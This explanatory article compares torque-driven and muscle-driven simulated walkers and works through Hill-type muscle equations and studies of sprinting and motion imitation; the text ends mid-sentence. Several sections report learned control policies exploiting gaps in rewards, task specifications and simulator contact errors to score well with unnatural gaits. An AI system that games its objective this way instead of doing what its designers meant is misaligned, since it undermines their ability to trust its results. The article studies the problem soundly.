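# Muscle actuation and metabolic cost as constraints on unphysical gaits

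## Background: simulated walkers, torque motors and muscles

A simulated walker is a computer model of a body, with rigid segments for the trunk, thighs, shanks and feet connected by joints. A physics program calculates how the body moves under gravity when simulated motors or muscles turn the joints. Roboticists use these models to develop controllers before risking hardware. Biomechanists use them to study human walking, and hope to use them to plan surgery and design prostheses.

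In a torque-driven model, the controller directly sets the turning force, or torque, at each joint, as an ideal motor would. In a muscle-driven model, the controller commands muscles, which produce the torques by pulling on the bones. Torque-driven models are simpler and need less computation, but they have a reputation for strange gaits. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Learning to Run challenge* that successful controllers in the standard torque-driven benchmarks typically show "substantial visual artifacts and non-naturalistic gaits". They conjectured that the same learning methods would produce more realistic movement if the body had biologically accurate muscles. A related idea is to penalize the walker for the effort or energy it uses.

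### How a walker learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a score. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network. It receives a description of the body's state (joint angles, speeds, perhaps the terrain ahead) and returns an action. The simulator applies the action, moves the body forward by a fraction of a second, and returns a new state and a number, the reward. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, which ends after a fixed time or when a stopping rule applies, most often a fall. Over very many episodes the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected sum of rewards,

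$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer's idea of walking has no influence beyond what the reward, the stopping rule and the body model express.

*MyoSuite* (Caggiano, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes robots and bodies in this same scheme. The action is a position, velocity or torque command for each joint of a robot, or a set of signals to the muscles of a muscle-driven body. Each muscle signal, called an excitation, is a number between 0 and 1. The muscle's active state, called its activation, follows the excitation with a delay.

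*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) describes a planar walker with nine degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and six motors. The walker is rewarded mainly for forward speed, and is penalised for large control signals and for letting its torso leave a permitted range of height and angle. The episode ends if it falls. The task is typical in specifying so little, and nothing in it describes a step. This leaves plenty of room for exploits, which are behaviours that score well by using a gap in the simulator, the body model or the reward instead of doing what the designer meant.

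### Gaits from torque-driven benchmarks

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged figure with six motors whose task is to run forward as fast as it can. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) gives its reward at each step as

$$r_t = \dot{x}_t - 0.1\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2,$$

which is forward speed minus a small charge for the size of the commands. In the standard version each command runs from −1 to 1, so all six motors at full power cost 0.6 per step, which the cheetah earns back by moving at 0.6 metres per second. Effort is nearly free.

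Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a HalfCheetah that learned to travel on its back. His best guess is that random exploration first found falling forward to be better than standing still, and the policy then found that one burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more reward. Once it was flipping every time, learning to push itself along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run. Irpan calls this a poor local optimum rather than reward hacking, a term he keeps for clever solutions that score above the intended one. Better exploration could free a walker that is merely stuck, but would only perfect a true exploit. In either case, the task has the same gap, because the reward has no term for posture. In the version that *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) uses, an episode lasts 1,000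 steps with no early termination, so the only penalty for falling over is lost speed.

Stopping rules help, but they did not prevent unnatural gaits in the humanoid that Heess and colleagues trained, which had 28 degrees of freedom and 21 motors. They tried ending the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet or, alternatively, within 1.1 metres of the ground. They still found the humanoid "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification" or to get stuck, with gaits they called entertaining but visually unsatisfactory. Runs with identical settings and different random seeds produced quite different behaviour. Some of these differences came with differences in learning speed or final score, and some did not. The runs with no difference in score are more troubling, because if two dissimilar gaits earn the same reward, there is no reason to expect more training to produce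 the human one.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reviews an experiment that multiplied a walker's default torque limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Higher limits led to higher reward but, according to the review, also make unnatural behaviour more likely. Low limits favoured natural movement, but below some threshold the walker failed to learn to walk.

Algorithms have improved a good deal since then, but the problem remains, and it is not specific to reinforcement learning. *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) applied a planning method, which searches for good actions inside the simulator instead of training a policy, to HumanoidBench, a suite of 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Optimising the benchmark's own sparse rewards again produced unrealistic behaviour, and adding reward terms for posture and smoothness fixed it. Many current systems avoid the problem by training the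 policy to copy recorded human motion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a muscle-driven body in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*. One reason they give is that policies with sparse, high-level objectives often produce peculiar gaits. They were writing about bodies with muscles, so the 2018 conjecture cannot be the full explanation.

### Three meanings of "unphysical"

People call a gait unphysical when it violates the laws of physics, when it demands more than muscles can deliver, or when a body could do it but people don't move that way. Muscles and effort penalties affect these three problems very differently.

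A gait violates physics when it exploits an error in the simulator. Simulators advance time in small steps and approximate the contact between foot and ground. If the approximation adds speed to a movement, that movement earns more reward and training reinforces it. In *DMAP* (2022), which trained policies for bodies of changing shape, a simulated cheetah could move its legs at very high speed until the researchers added a clipping step that removed what they described as unusual behaviour of the simulator.

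The clearest measurements come from a different kind of simulator, a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's motion. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt such networks for the legged robot ANYmal D from 10,000 rows of data that contained no falls. The failed policies trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes, but in all 80 episodes of a physics simulation. A conventional engine computes contact from equations and should have far fewer errors this large, but training for reward pushes a policy toward exploiting them in the same way.

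Simulator errors should be fixed in the physics engine, with shorter time steps or a better contact model. Muscles and effort costs do not correct these errors, but they may incidentally make them harder to exploit. Muscles respond with a delay, so they are poorly suited to producing the rapid jitter that provokes contact errors, and a high effort cost could outweigh the reward from some exploits. The errors remain in the engine, however, and another policy can still exploit them.

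A muscle model addresses gaits that exceed what muscles can do. *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (2019) trained a simulated human with constant joint torque limits, and it learned to walk with unnaturally fast ankle movements. A real ankle is weaker when it is far flexed or extended, and also when the knee is bent, so a constant limit allows full torque in postures where a person can produce little. Model muscles reduce this excess strength because the force they can deliver depends on their length and speed as well as on the command. The size of the reduction depends on the strength values the modeller chooses.

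The same experiments also produced a gait that is well within human strength but that people don't normally use to get around. When the researchers lowered the weight on the energy penalty, the walker with constant limits hopped instead of walking, with its ankles moving about as fast as before. Limits that varied with posture, as human limits do, made the movement look more natural, but the walker still hopped when the energy weight was low. Limits on force can't rule out hopping, but a higher weight on the energy penalty prevented it.

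A cost function can therefore address gaits that are possible but unlike human ones, provided that human gaits are roughly those that use little energy. There is some evidence for this outside simulation. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a robot that swung its arms in opposition to its legs, as people do, although the reward had no term for the arms. The reward did include energy terms, but the researchers say only that the arm swing "might suggest" an energy saving.

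A muscle model limits what a walker can do however large the reward, whereas a policy will accept a cost whenever the extra speed earns more reward than the cost subtracts. HalfCheetah's cost is so small that almost any gain in speed outweighs it. A policy can also find unintended ways to keep the cost low. In *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025) had to add a separate penalty because muscle-driven walkers can over-extend the knee and rest on the joint's end stop, which takes hardly any muscle activity.

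More than one of these complaints can apply to the same gait, and sometimes nobody can tell which do. The cheetah on its back certainly moves unlike an animal, but we can't tell from its model whether an animal could supply the torques.

### Terms for describing a gait

A gait cycle runs from one contact of a foot with the ground to that foot's next contact. The leg is in stance while its foot is on the ground. Stance ends at toe-off, and the leg then moves forward through the air in swing. Li and colleagues describe the usual pattern in walking, in which the hip extends through stance, the knee bends slightly after contact to absorb the impact, and the ankle pushes off sharply at the end. The ground reaction force is the force with which the ground pushes on the foot. Its vertical part has two peaks in walking, one as the leading leg takes the body's weight and one as the trailing leg pushes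 off, but a single large peak in running. A simulated walk that lacks the double peak loads its legs differently than people do, even if the joint angles look right.

A joint moment is the net turning effect at a joint. A torque-driven controller sets it directly. In a body, it is the sum of each muscle's force multiplied by its moment arm (the lever distance from the joint), plus the contribution of ligaments and other passive tissue. Muscles can only pull, so a joint needs muscles on both sides to move both ways, and in practice it has several on each. Caggiano and colleagues put the human total at about 600 muscles for about 300 joints. Because of this surplus, called muscle redundancy, many patterns of activation produce the same motion.

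Redundancy makes it hard to judge a gait by eye. A policy can make the correct movement with unrealistic muscle coordination, as Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MSK-Bench*. Researchers check for this by comparing the simulated activations with electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of a person's muscles and shows when they switch on and off.

### Simulators and body models

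OpenSim is the long-established open-source simulator in biomechanics, and its models include muscles, tendons and ligaments. Kidziński and colleagues built their competition on it. Entrants' controllers sent 18 muscle excitations every 10 milliseconds for up to 10 simulated seconds. Models this detailed are slow to simulate, which is a serious drawback for a learning method that needs millions of steps.

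MuJoCo is a fast physics engine from robotics, and most of the torque-driven benchmarks above run on it. MyoSuite adds musculoskeletal models to MuJoCo. Caggiano and colleagues converted its first models from OpenSim and measured them running 70 to 4,000 times faster. In their checks, which did not cover legs, muscle forces differed from the OpenSim originals by about 2% of peak force in the elbow and 4% in the hand.

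Thomas Geijtenbeek wrote Hyfydy to model muscles and contact in as much detail as OpenSim with less computing time. Researchers usually run it through SCONE, open-source software for predictive simulation, which generates movement from a body model and an objective without tracking recorded motion. Hyfydy and MyoSuite differ in how they model muscles and tendons and in how they set the time step. Schumacher and colleagues report that Hyfydy adjusts its step to limit numerical error and averaged about 0.00014 seconds on their largest model, while MyoSuite used a fixed step of 0.001 seconds.

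They trained walkers on the first four models in the table below. The full-body model, MyoFullBody, comes from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | Muscles | Engine | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 | 9 | 18 | Hyfydy | Planar; trunk and pelvis in one piece |
| H1622 | 16 | 22 | Hyfydy | 3D; trunk and pelvis in one piece |
| H2190 | 21 | 90 | Hyfydy | 3D; trunk moves on the pelvis |
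| MyoLeg | 20 | 80 | MuJoCo | 3D; trunk and pelvis in one piece, jointed toes |
| MyoFullBody | 72 | 416 | MuJoCo | 3D; whole body with arms and fingers |

A model's number of degrees of freedom can differ from its number of joints. The OpenSim model in the running competition had nine degrees of freedom, like H0918, but three described the pelvis moving relative to the ground. The other six were one for each hip, knee and ankle, so 18 muscles moved six joints. MyoFullBody has 123 joints, many of which depend on one another, and 72 degrees of freedom. With the finger muscles switched off, it has 32 degrees of freedom and 354 muscles.

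Muscle counts depend partly on how finely a modeller divides the same anatomy. *Beyond Kinematics* (2026), which compares simulators for muscle-driven imitation, notes that MyoFullBody represents each gluteus maximus with three actuators and H2190 with one. The paper also reduces MyoFullBody to the muscles that H2190 represents with 90 actuators, which leaves 240 actuators.

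## How a Hill-type muscle limits joint torque

When a torque-driven controller commands 150 newton metres at a joint, the joint receives that torque in the same time step, whatever its angle or speed. A Hill-type muscle model instead computes the torque from the command through a series of equations. The model is named after A. V. Hill, who worked with frog muscles at maximum activation. Later researchers extended his relationship between force, length and speed to partly active muscles, according to *Neural networks estimate muscle force in dynamic conditions*. Physiologists now have a more detailed theory of how protein filaments inside a muscle fibre produce force, but *Numerical instability of Hill-type muscle models* says that large simulations still use Hill-type models because they have few parameters and need little computing.

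This example compares a joint driven by two opposed muscles, a flexor that bends it and an extensor that straightens it, with a joint driven by an ideal motor. Each muscle can pull with at most 3,000 N when its length isn't changing and has a moment arm of 0.05 m, so it can exert a torque of up to 150 N m. The motor can exert up to 150 N m in either direction.

### From excitation to activation

The controller sends each muscle an excitation $u$ between 0 and 1. The activation $a$ moves toward it at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

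$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{u-a}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \begin{cases}\tau_{\text{act}} & \text{if } u > a\\ \tau_{\text{deact}} & \text{if } u \le a\end{cases}$$

OpenSim's *First-Order Activation Dynamics* gives typical time constants of 10 milliseconds for the rise in muscle activation and 40 for the fall. A nerve signal releases calcium ions inside the fibre, which lets the filaments bind and pull. Activation falls more slowly than it rises because the fibre must take the calcium back up before it can relax, and this uptake is slower than the release.

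Suppose the extensor is fully active and the flexor is off, and the controller switches both commands at once. The flexor's activation rises as $1-e^{-t/10}$ and the extensor's falls as $e^{-t/40}$, with $t$ in milliseconds. If the joint is still and both muscles are at their best length, the net torque toward flexion is

$$M(t) = 150\left(1 - e^{-t/10} - e^{-t/40}\right)\ \text{N m}.$$

| Time after the switch | Flexor activation | Extensor activation | Net torque |
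|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 1 | −150 N m |
| 10 ms | 0.63 | 0.78 | −22 N m |
| 20 ms | 0.86 | 0.61 | 39 N m |
| 50 ms | 0.99 | 0.29 | 106 N m |
| 100 ms | 1.00 | 0.08 | 138 N m |

The ideal motor switches from −150 to 150 N m instantly. The muscle pair still produces torque in the old direction for about 13 milliseconds and takes about 92 milliseconds to reach 90% of its full torque. Nearly all of the later delay comes from the extensor, which relaxes slowly.

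In OpenSim's own version, the time constants change with activation. The rise uses $\tau_{\text{act}}(0.5+1.5a)$ and the fall uses $\tau_{\text{deact}}/(0.5+1.5a)$, so a fully active muscle begins to relax with a time constant of 20 milliseconds instead of 40. This makes the net torque after 20 milliseconds about 49 N m. Both versions simplify a wide biological variation. In isolated twitches, the delay between the nerve signal and peak force ranges from about 5 milliseconds in fast eye muscles to 40 or 50 in muscles with many slow fibres.

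The same equation suppresses vibration. If a controller alternates full commands to the two muscles every 10 milliseconds, neither has time to relax, and both activations settle into a cycle between about 0.69 and 0.89. The net torque swings by only about 29 N m in either direction, compared with 150 N m for the motor. Because both muscles stay highly active, any effort cost penalizes the vibration heavily.

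Activation dynamics therefore rules out instant torque reversals and most of the rapid shaking that torque-driven policies can produce. It has little effect on slower unnatural movements. A leg swing in walking lasts around 0.4 seconds, long enough for either muscle to switch fully on or off, so a walker can still drag a foot or swing its leg out sideways. The equation also omits the time that signals take to travel along nerves. Unless the designer adds that delay separately, the policy can react to a stumble faster than a person could.

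### Fibre length

Activation sets the fraction of the muscle's available force that it uses. How much is available depends on the length and speed of its fibres. *Building a Bird*, a study of wing muscles in growing birds, writes out the formula from one of OpenSim's standard muscle models:

$$F = F_0\left[a\, f_L(\tilde l)\, f_V(\tilde v) + f_{PE}(\tilde l)\right]\cos\alpha$$

Here $F_0$ is the muscle's maximum force at constant length, 3,000 N in the example. $\tilde l$ is the fibre's length as a fraction of its optimal length, at which it pulls hardest, and $\tilde v$ is its speed as a fraction of its maximum speed. The curves $f_L$ and $f_V$ describe how length and speed affect active force, $f_{PE}$ describes the passive force of stretched tissue, and $\alpha$ is the pennation angle, the angle at which the fibres meet the tendon.

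The active force-length curve is a hump with its peak at the optimal length. *A Neuro-Musculo-Skeletal Model for Insects With Data-driven Optimization* uses a flexible formula for it,

$$f_L(\tilde l) = \exp\left(-\left|\frac{\tilde l^{\,\beta}-1}{\omega}\right|^{\rho}\right),$$

in which $\omega$ sets the width and $\beta$ and $\rho$ set the shape. With illustrative values of $\beta=1$, $\rho=2$ and $\omega=0.45$, a fibre at 70% of its optimal length can produce 64% of its maximum force. The flexor's limit falls from 150 to 96 N m.

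A small joint rotation is enough to shorten the fibres this much. If the flexor's fibres have an optimal length of 6 cm, the tendon doesn't stretch and the lever is 5 cm, turning the joint about 21 degrees shortens the fibres by 1.8 cm, or 30% of their optimal length. A joint therefore can't be equally strong at every angle unless its muscles' curves happen to cancel, which is unlikely. Joints lose the most strength near the ends of their range, so a crouched or overextended gait that seemed to need little effort under constant torque limits may become weak. It is still possible if the muscles have enough strength left in those postures.

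Past a threshold length, muscle tissue pulls back like a stiffening spring, even when the muscle is inactive. This passive force resists movement toward the end of a joint's range, but it also gives the walker a force that its controller didn't have to produce.

### Fibre speed

A muscle gets weaker the faster it shortens. Hill's curve for shortening is

$$f_V = \frac{1-s}{1+s/k},$$

where $s$ is the shortening speed as a fraction of the maximum and $k$ sets the curvature. A smaller $k$ bends the curve more sharply, so that force drops sooner. With $k = 0.25$, shortening at half the maximum speed gives $0.5/(1+2)$, or one sixth of the force. The fully active flexor then produces 25 N m, and at its maximum speed it produces none.

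If the fibres can shorten by ten optimal lengths per second, a common setting, the 6 cm fibre has a maximum speed of 0.6 metres per second, which corresponds to a joint speed of 12 radians per second. The 25 N m therefore applies at 6 radians per second, and falls to about 16 N m if the fibre is also at 70% of its optimal length. The ideal motor still delivers 150 N m at 12 radians per second, which is 1,800 watts of mechanical power. The flexor's power peaks at about 170 watts, near 31% of its maximum speed, and falls on either side. Full torque at any speed is perhaps the least lifelike property of an ideal motor, and the walker with constant torque limits and unnaturally fast ankles had it too.

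In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) observed this limit in a policy rewarded for sprinting with H2190, the body with 90 muscles. As the leg swung forward, the policy fully activated two hip flexors, but their fibres were shortening at two to three optimal lengths per second, where the maximum is ten. At the fastest shortening, the two muscles produced 26% and 33% of the force they could produce at constant length. Hill's curve with $k=0.25$ gives 32% at three tenths of maximum speed, so the example is close to what happens in a learned sprint.

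The curve also means that a muscle needs more activation to produce a given force when it shortens faster. The flexor can make 25 N m with an activation of about 0.17 when the joint is still, but needs full activation at half its maximum speed. *Running Economy from a Muscle Energetics Perspective* makes the same point about living runners: a muscle that can do its job while shortening more slowly needs less activation, and so less energy. A penalty on activation is therefore larger for fast movement, even though speed doesn't appear in it.

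When an active muscle lengthens, its force rises above the constant-length value and levels off. The height of this plateau is one of several numbers that differ between simulators. The plotting code that DeepMind (2021) published for MuJoCo's muscle model defaults to a plateau of 1.2 times the maximum constant-length force, an active force range of 0.5 to 1.6 optimal lengths, and a maximum shortening speed of 1.5 optimal lengths per second. A modeller can override these defaults. Lee and colleagues' model in Hyfydy used a maximum shortening speed of ten lengths per second. At 1.5 lengths per second, the example flexor would lose all active force once the joint turned at 1.8 radians per second, which is too slow for a normal step.

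### Tendon, fibre angle and moment arm

The fibres don't pull on the bone directly. They pull on a tendon, which stretches under load, and the two forces have to match:

$$F_0\left[a\, f_L(\tilde l)\, f_V(\tilde v) + f_{PE}(\tilde l)\right]\cos\alpha = F_0\, f_T(\tilde l_T)$$

The function $f_T$ gives the tendon's force at its current length $\tilde l_T$. OpenSim's *Millard 2012 Muscle Models* describes how a simulator uses the balance between muscle and tendon force. The joint angles fix the combined length of muscle and tendon. The simulator tracks the fibre length, gets the tendon length by subtraction, and uses $f_T$ to find the tendon's force. It then solves for the fibre speed at which the muscle would produce the same force, and uses that speed to update the fibre length for the next step.

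The calculation divides by activation, so it fails for a muscle that is completely off. OpenSim's standard remedy is to keep activation above a minimum, 0.01 by default, so each muscle in the example always produces a torque of about 1.5 N m. Another remedy is to add a small damper alongside the fibres. If the tendon is stiff, a modeller can skip the balance and treat the tendon as a cable of fixed length. This simplifies the simulation, but the tendon can no longer store and return energy.

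Pennation reduces the force on the bone, because only the part of the fibres' pull that lies along the tendon reaches it. At 25 degrees, $\cos\alpha$ is about 0.91, and the flexor's 150 N m would become 136 N m. OpenSim keeps the thickness of the muscle constant, so the fibres tilt further as they shorten. At 70% of their optimal length, they would be at about 37 degrees and transmit only 80% of their force. But angled packing also lets many short fibres fit into a given space, which raises $F_0$.

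The last step converts force into torque:

$$M = \sum_i r_i(q)\,F_i, \qquad r_i(q) = -\frac{\partial l_i}{\partial q}$$

The moment arm $r_i$ is the rate at which the combined muscle-tendon length $l_i$ decreases as the joint angle $q$ increases. The moment arm usually varies with the joint angle, which is a second reason strength depends on posture.

A longer moment arm gives more torque when the joint is still but makes the fibres shorten faster for the same joint speed. Doubling the flexor's moment arm to 0.1 m would raise its torque limit to 300 N m in a still joint, but at 6 radians per second the fibres would already be at maximum speed and the torque would be zero. Halving the moment arm to 0.025 m would leave 75 N m in a still joint but about 28 N m at 6 radians per second, slightly more than the original 25. A torque-driven model doesn't have this trade-off, because its designer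 can raise a torque limit without reducing the torque available at speed. Real and simulated hips may still benefit from a longer moment arm. In *A simulation framework to determine optimal strength training and musculoskeletal geometry*, larger moment arms and larger muscles at the hip each led to faster sprinting.

Muscles can only pull, so every $F_i$ is zero or positive. Strong flexors therefore can't make up for weak extensors when a joint has to produce extension torque. OpenSim's rigid-tendon version explicitly sets a minimum force of zero, because its formula could otherwise return a negative force.

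Many muscles also cross more than one joint, as Caggiano and colleagues point out, whereas a robot usually has one motor per joint. The gastrocnemius in the calf extends the ankle and bends the knee. Activating it for push-off therefore also produces a bending torque at the knee, which the policy has to either use or cancel with another muscle. As a result, some combinations of joint torques take a lot of energy, and others are impossible at full strength.

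### How the force-velocity curve damps disturbances

The loss of force in a shortening muscle helps the joint resist disturbances. Suppose the flexor and extensor are both at half activation, each producing a torque of 75 N m, so the joint is in balance. A knock then starts the joint bending at 1 radian per second. The flexor's fibres shorten at one twelfth of their maximum speed, and its torque drops to about 52 N m. The extensor's fibres lengthen, so its torque is at least 75 N m. A net torque of at least 23 N m therefore opposes the movement, without any change in the controller's command.

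An ideal motor holding the same balance would produce zero torque until the policy observed the disturbance and responded. A robot designer can add damping to the joint, and many torque-driven models have some, but it is usually constant, whereas muscle damping grows with activation. *Numerical instability of Hill-type muscle models* describes the velocity term as a gain that multiplies the muscle's force at its current length. With both muscles fully active, the opposing torque in the example doubles to at least 47 N m, and with both relaxed it almost disappears. A walker can therefore steady a joint by co-contraction, though this takes effort.

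Damping slows a disturbance but doesn't return the joint to its original position. The slope of the force-length curve helps do that below the optimal length, where a fibre gets stronger when stretched and weaker when shortened. Above the optimal length, the active part of the curve has the opposite effect. A stretchy tendon softens all these responses because it takes up some of a sudden movement before the fibres do.

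Lee and colleagues connect this to a theory of human control in which the brain issues commands only now and then, while reflexes and the springiness and damping of muscle keep the movement on course between commands. For the same reason, a policy that controls muscles might work better at a low command rate than one that sets torques directly.

The speed effect also makes the delayed reversal less simple than the table suggests, because muscles can brake a fast limb more strongly than they can speed it up. If the joint is already straightening at 6 radians per second when the controller switches from extensor to flexor, then after 20 milliseconds the shortening extensor adds only about 15 N m, while the lengthening flexor produces at least 130 N m. The net braking torque is at least 115 N m, compared with 39 N m in a still joint. If the joint is instead bending at that speed, the flexor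 produces only 22 N m and the half-relaxed extensor resists with at least 91 N m.

### Outside the muscle equations

The muscle equations calculate force from a command, a length and a speed. The physics engine calculates ground contact separately, so a muscle-driven leg is subject to the same contact errors as a torque-driven one. Denayer, Alfio and colleagues (2025), in *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*, also treat the contact model as a modelling choice separate from the number of muscles and the degrees of freedom.

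The equations also leave out fatigue, so a standard Hill-type muscle can stay at full activation for a whole episode without losing strength. Caggiano and colleagues added an optional fatigue model to MyoSuite, in which fibre types differ in how they contribute to force and resist fatigue.

A muscle model also does not penalize any of the torques it permits, so a walker can still limp or hold its arms out if its muscles are strong enough.

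### Which limits slow a sprinter

The example shows that each muscle property can reduce torque, but not which properties matter when a whole body moves. Sprinting is a good test because it pushes muscles to their limits and has an obvious measure of performance, speed. *Theoretical analysis of limitations to maximum sprinting speed* (2010) explains that it removes individual properties in simulation because nobody can do this in a living muscle.

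In *Limitations to maximum sprinting speed imposed by muscle mechanical properties*, Miller, Umberger and Caldwell (2012) simulated sprinting with a two-dimensional body driven by Hill-type muscles. The initial results compared favourably with the movements, forces and EMG of human sprinters. Then they removed one muscle property at a time and measured the change in top speed. Finally, they removed all of these properties, leaving a body driven by optimised joint torques.

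| Property removed | Change in top speed |
|---|---|
| Force-velocity relationship | +15% |
| Delay between excitation and activation | +8% |
| Force-length relationship | +4% |
| Stretch of the elastic tissue in series with the fibres | −26% |
| All of them (joint torques) | +22% |

The force-velocity curve limits running speed more than any other single muscle property, as many biomechanists had suspected. Lee and colleagues point to the same limit in their own sprinter, which ran faster when they relaxed it. The activation delay has the second-largest effect, about half as large. Removing the force-length curve mainly lengthened the stride, while removing any of the other properties changed both stride length and stride frequency.

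Removing tendon elasticity has the opposite effect, because elastic tissue helps a sprinter. The properties also interact strongly. If the four separate effects simply multiplied, removing all four properties would have slowed the model by about 4%, but it ran 22% faster. A plausible explanation is that an elastic tendon helps partly by taking up some of the movement, so that the fibres can shorten more slowly, which only benefits fibres that weaken with speed.

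A gain of 22% is modest next to the example, where a motor had six times the torque of a muscle at half its maximum speed. A follow-up study, *Sensitivity of maximum sprinting speed to characteristic parameters* (2012), suggests why. It separately varied three features of the force-velocity curve, namely the maximum shortening speed, a shape parameter that plays the role of $k$ above, and the height of the plateau for lengthening muscles. Changing the maximum shortening speed across its physiological range moved the top sprinting speed between 5.22 and 6.91 metres per second, the widest range of the three, while changing the plateau moved it only between 6.23 and 6.70. The fastest sprint, at 7.17 metres per second, came from the highest value of the shape parameter, which corresponds to muscles made entirely of fast-twitch fibres. At that value the curve bends least, so force drops more slowly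 as the muscle shortens faster. The muscles mostly shortened at moderate speeds, where the shape parameter matters most.

Changing muscle properties slightly can rank their importance differently from removing each one altogether. In *Predictive simulations of human sprinting*, Lin and Pandy (2022) used a three-dimensional skeleton with 86 muscle-tendon units and raised individual leg-muscle properties in steps. A 10% increase in strength made the model 5.9% faster. The same increase made it 4.7% faster when applied to the length of the fibre bundles, 2.4% for maximum shortening speed, and 0.3% for tendon compliance. Part of the gain from longer fibres probably comes from faster shortening, because a longer fibre shortens by more metres per second at the same number of lengths per second.

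Strength had the largest effect, and in these models the modeller sets it for each muscle through the parameter $F_0$. Doubling $F_0$ doubles the active force at every length and speed without changing any of the curves, so a muscle-driven body can have correct muscle physiology and still be far stronger than a person.

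## Muscle and torque actuation compared in the same tasks

The obvious way to test whether muscles prevent strange movement is to train the same body on the same task twice, once with torques and once with muscles. The result is hard to interpret because the swap changes three things at once. Muscles limit torque according to posture and speed. They give the joint built-in feedback, so the torque changes as the joint moves even if the command stays the same. They also increase the number of commands, since every joint needs at least two muscles.

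### Copying recorded movement

Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, compared four kinds of action on three planar bodies: a biped with seven rigid links, a raptor with 19 and a dog with 21. The policy set joint torques, target joint angles, target joint speeds or muscle activations. For a target angle $\hat q$, a simple controller at the joint produced the torque

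$$\tau = k_p(\hat q - q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

which pulls the joint toward the target like a spring and resists movement like a damper. The muscles were Hill-type with elastic tendons, but the policy set their activation directly, so they responded without delay.

The reward measured how closely the body followed a reference motion, with half the weight on pose. Every policy trained with the same algorithm for about a million iterations, or roughly six days of simulated time. The scores below range from 0 to 1, the highest possible reward.

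| Body and motion | Torques | Target angles | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walk | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped, run | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor, run (hand-made reference) | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog, bound | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Controllers that used muscles scored higher than those that used torques in six of the seven motions tested. Controllers that set target angles for a spring and damper at each joint scored higher than the muscle controllers in six of the seven, and usually learned faster. Most of the improvement over torques therefore didn't require muscle physiology. The muscle controllers had the advantage in tuning, though, because the researchers spent about 50 hours optimising the muscle parameters for each motion and set the spring and damper values by hand.

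Peng and van de Panne thought the tuned muscles produced the most natural motion, and noted that the reward doesn't capture this well. When they pushed the bodies at random, the torque policy was the least robust for the walking biped, but the muscle policy was the least robust for the running raptor. Torque policies got worse faster when commands came less often, whereas muscle policies seemed to do better at low command rates. That fits the idea that muscle mechanics steady a body between commands, although the researchers said they could not yet explain it.

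In *KinTwin*, Cotton (2025) compared muscle and torque actuation on a 3D human body, using 34 hours of recordings from 467 people, most of whom had movement impairments. The torque-driven model had a motor for each of its 34 joint movements. The muscle-driven model replaced the leg motors with 92 muscles and kept motors above the pelvis. The results below come from people whose recordings were not used to train the policy.

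| Measure | Torques | Muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Recordings it failed to complete | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Mean joint-angle error | 0.65° | 1.68° |
| Ankle error | 0.7° | 3.5° |
| Error in timing of foot contact | 80 ms | 120 ms |

The muscle-driven model did worse on all these measures despite twice the training. Some of its muscles also reached maximum activation in regular walking, so the model may be too weak in places or may coordinate its muscles badly.

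Many of the participants leaned on canes, walkers or therapists, so Cotton let the policy in both models apply external forces and torques directly to the pelvis, with a penalty in the reward. Without this help, the torque-driven model failed on 61% of the recordings, partly because many of those movements needed outside support. Cotton reports no such test for the muscle-driven model, so its close tracking doesn't show that the muscles could produce the movements unaided.

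*ImpedanceMimic* (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly by using the same skeleton, inertias, joint ranges and contact points for its 80-muscle body as for the other kinds of action. The muscle-driven body completed fewer of the flexion and jumping motions. The paper suggests that rigid tendons, which store no elastic energy, may be responsible. It adds that MuscleMimic, Li and colleagues' imitation system, could jump only with five times the normal maximum muscle force and extra training on that one motion.

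Imitation experiments can show how much muscle actuation reduces accuracy, but they are a poor test for exploits because the reference motion already guides the policy toward a good gait, whichever actuator it uses.

### Learning without a recording

In *Learning with Muscles*, Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) gave their models an objective but no motion to copy. The models were a two-joint arm, a planar biped with seven powered joints and a 3D body with eight. They were tested on reaching, hitting a ball, squatting, hopping and jumping, but not walking. The study used three learning methods: an evolutionary search over whole command sequences, a planner that kept revising its commands during the movement, and reinforcement learning. To make the comparison fair, the researchers based each torque limit on the highest torque the muscle-driven body had used in the same task.

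Muscle-driven models needed less data than torque-driven ones to learn precise or smooth reaching, squatting and hopping, and their results varied less from run to run. Torque-driven models did as well or better at hitting a ball, reaching fast and jumping high, which reward a strong, quick movement and don't require the body to settle afterwards.

Muscles also made the learning algorithm easier to tune. The researchers tested 50 random settings at a time on precise reaching and used the best to choose the next 50. By the seventh round, almost every setting worked for muscles, while only a few worked well for torques. They then hung a ball from the arm's hand by a cable, a load that neither policy had been trained on. The muscle-driven arm circled within about 3 cm of its target, while the torque-driven arm swung unstably. Both arms did well with a fixed 1.5 kg weight in the hand.

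The hopping task is the most relevant to exploits. At each step the biped earned

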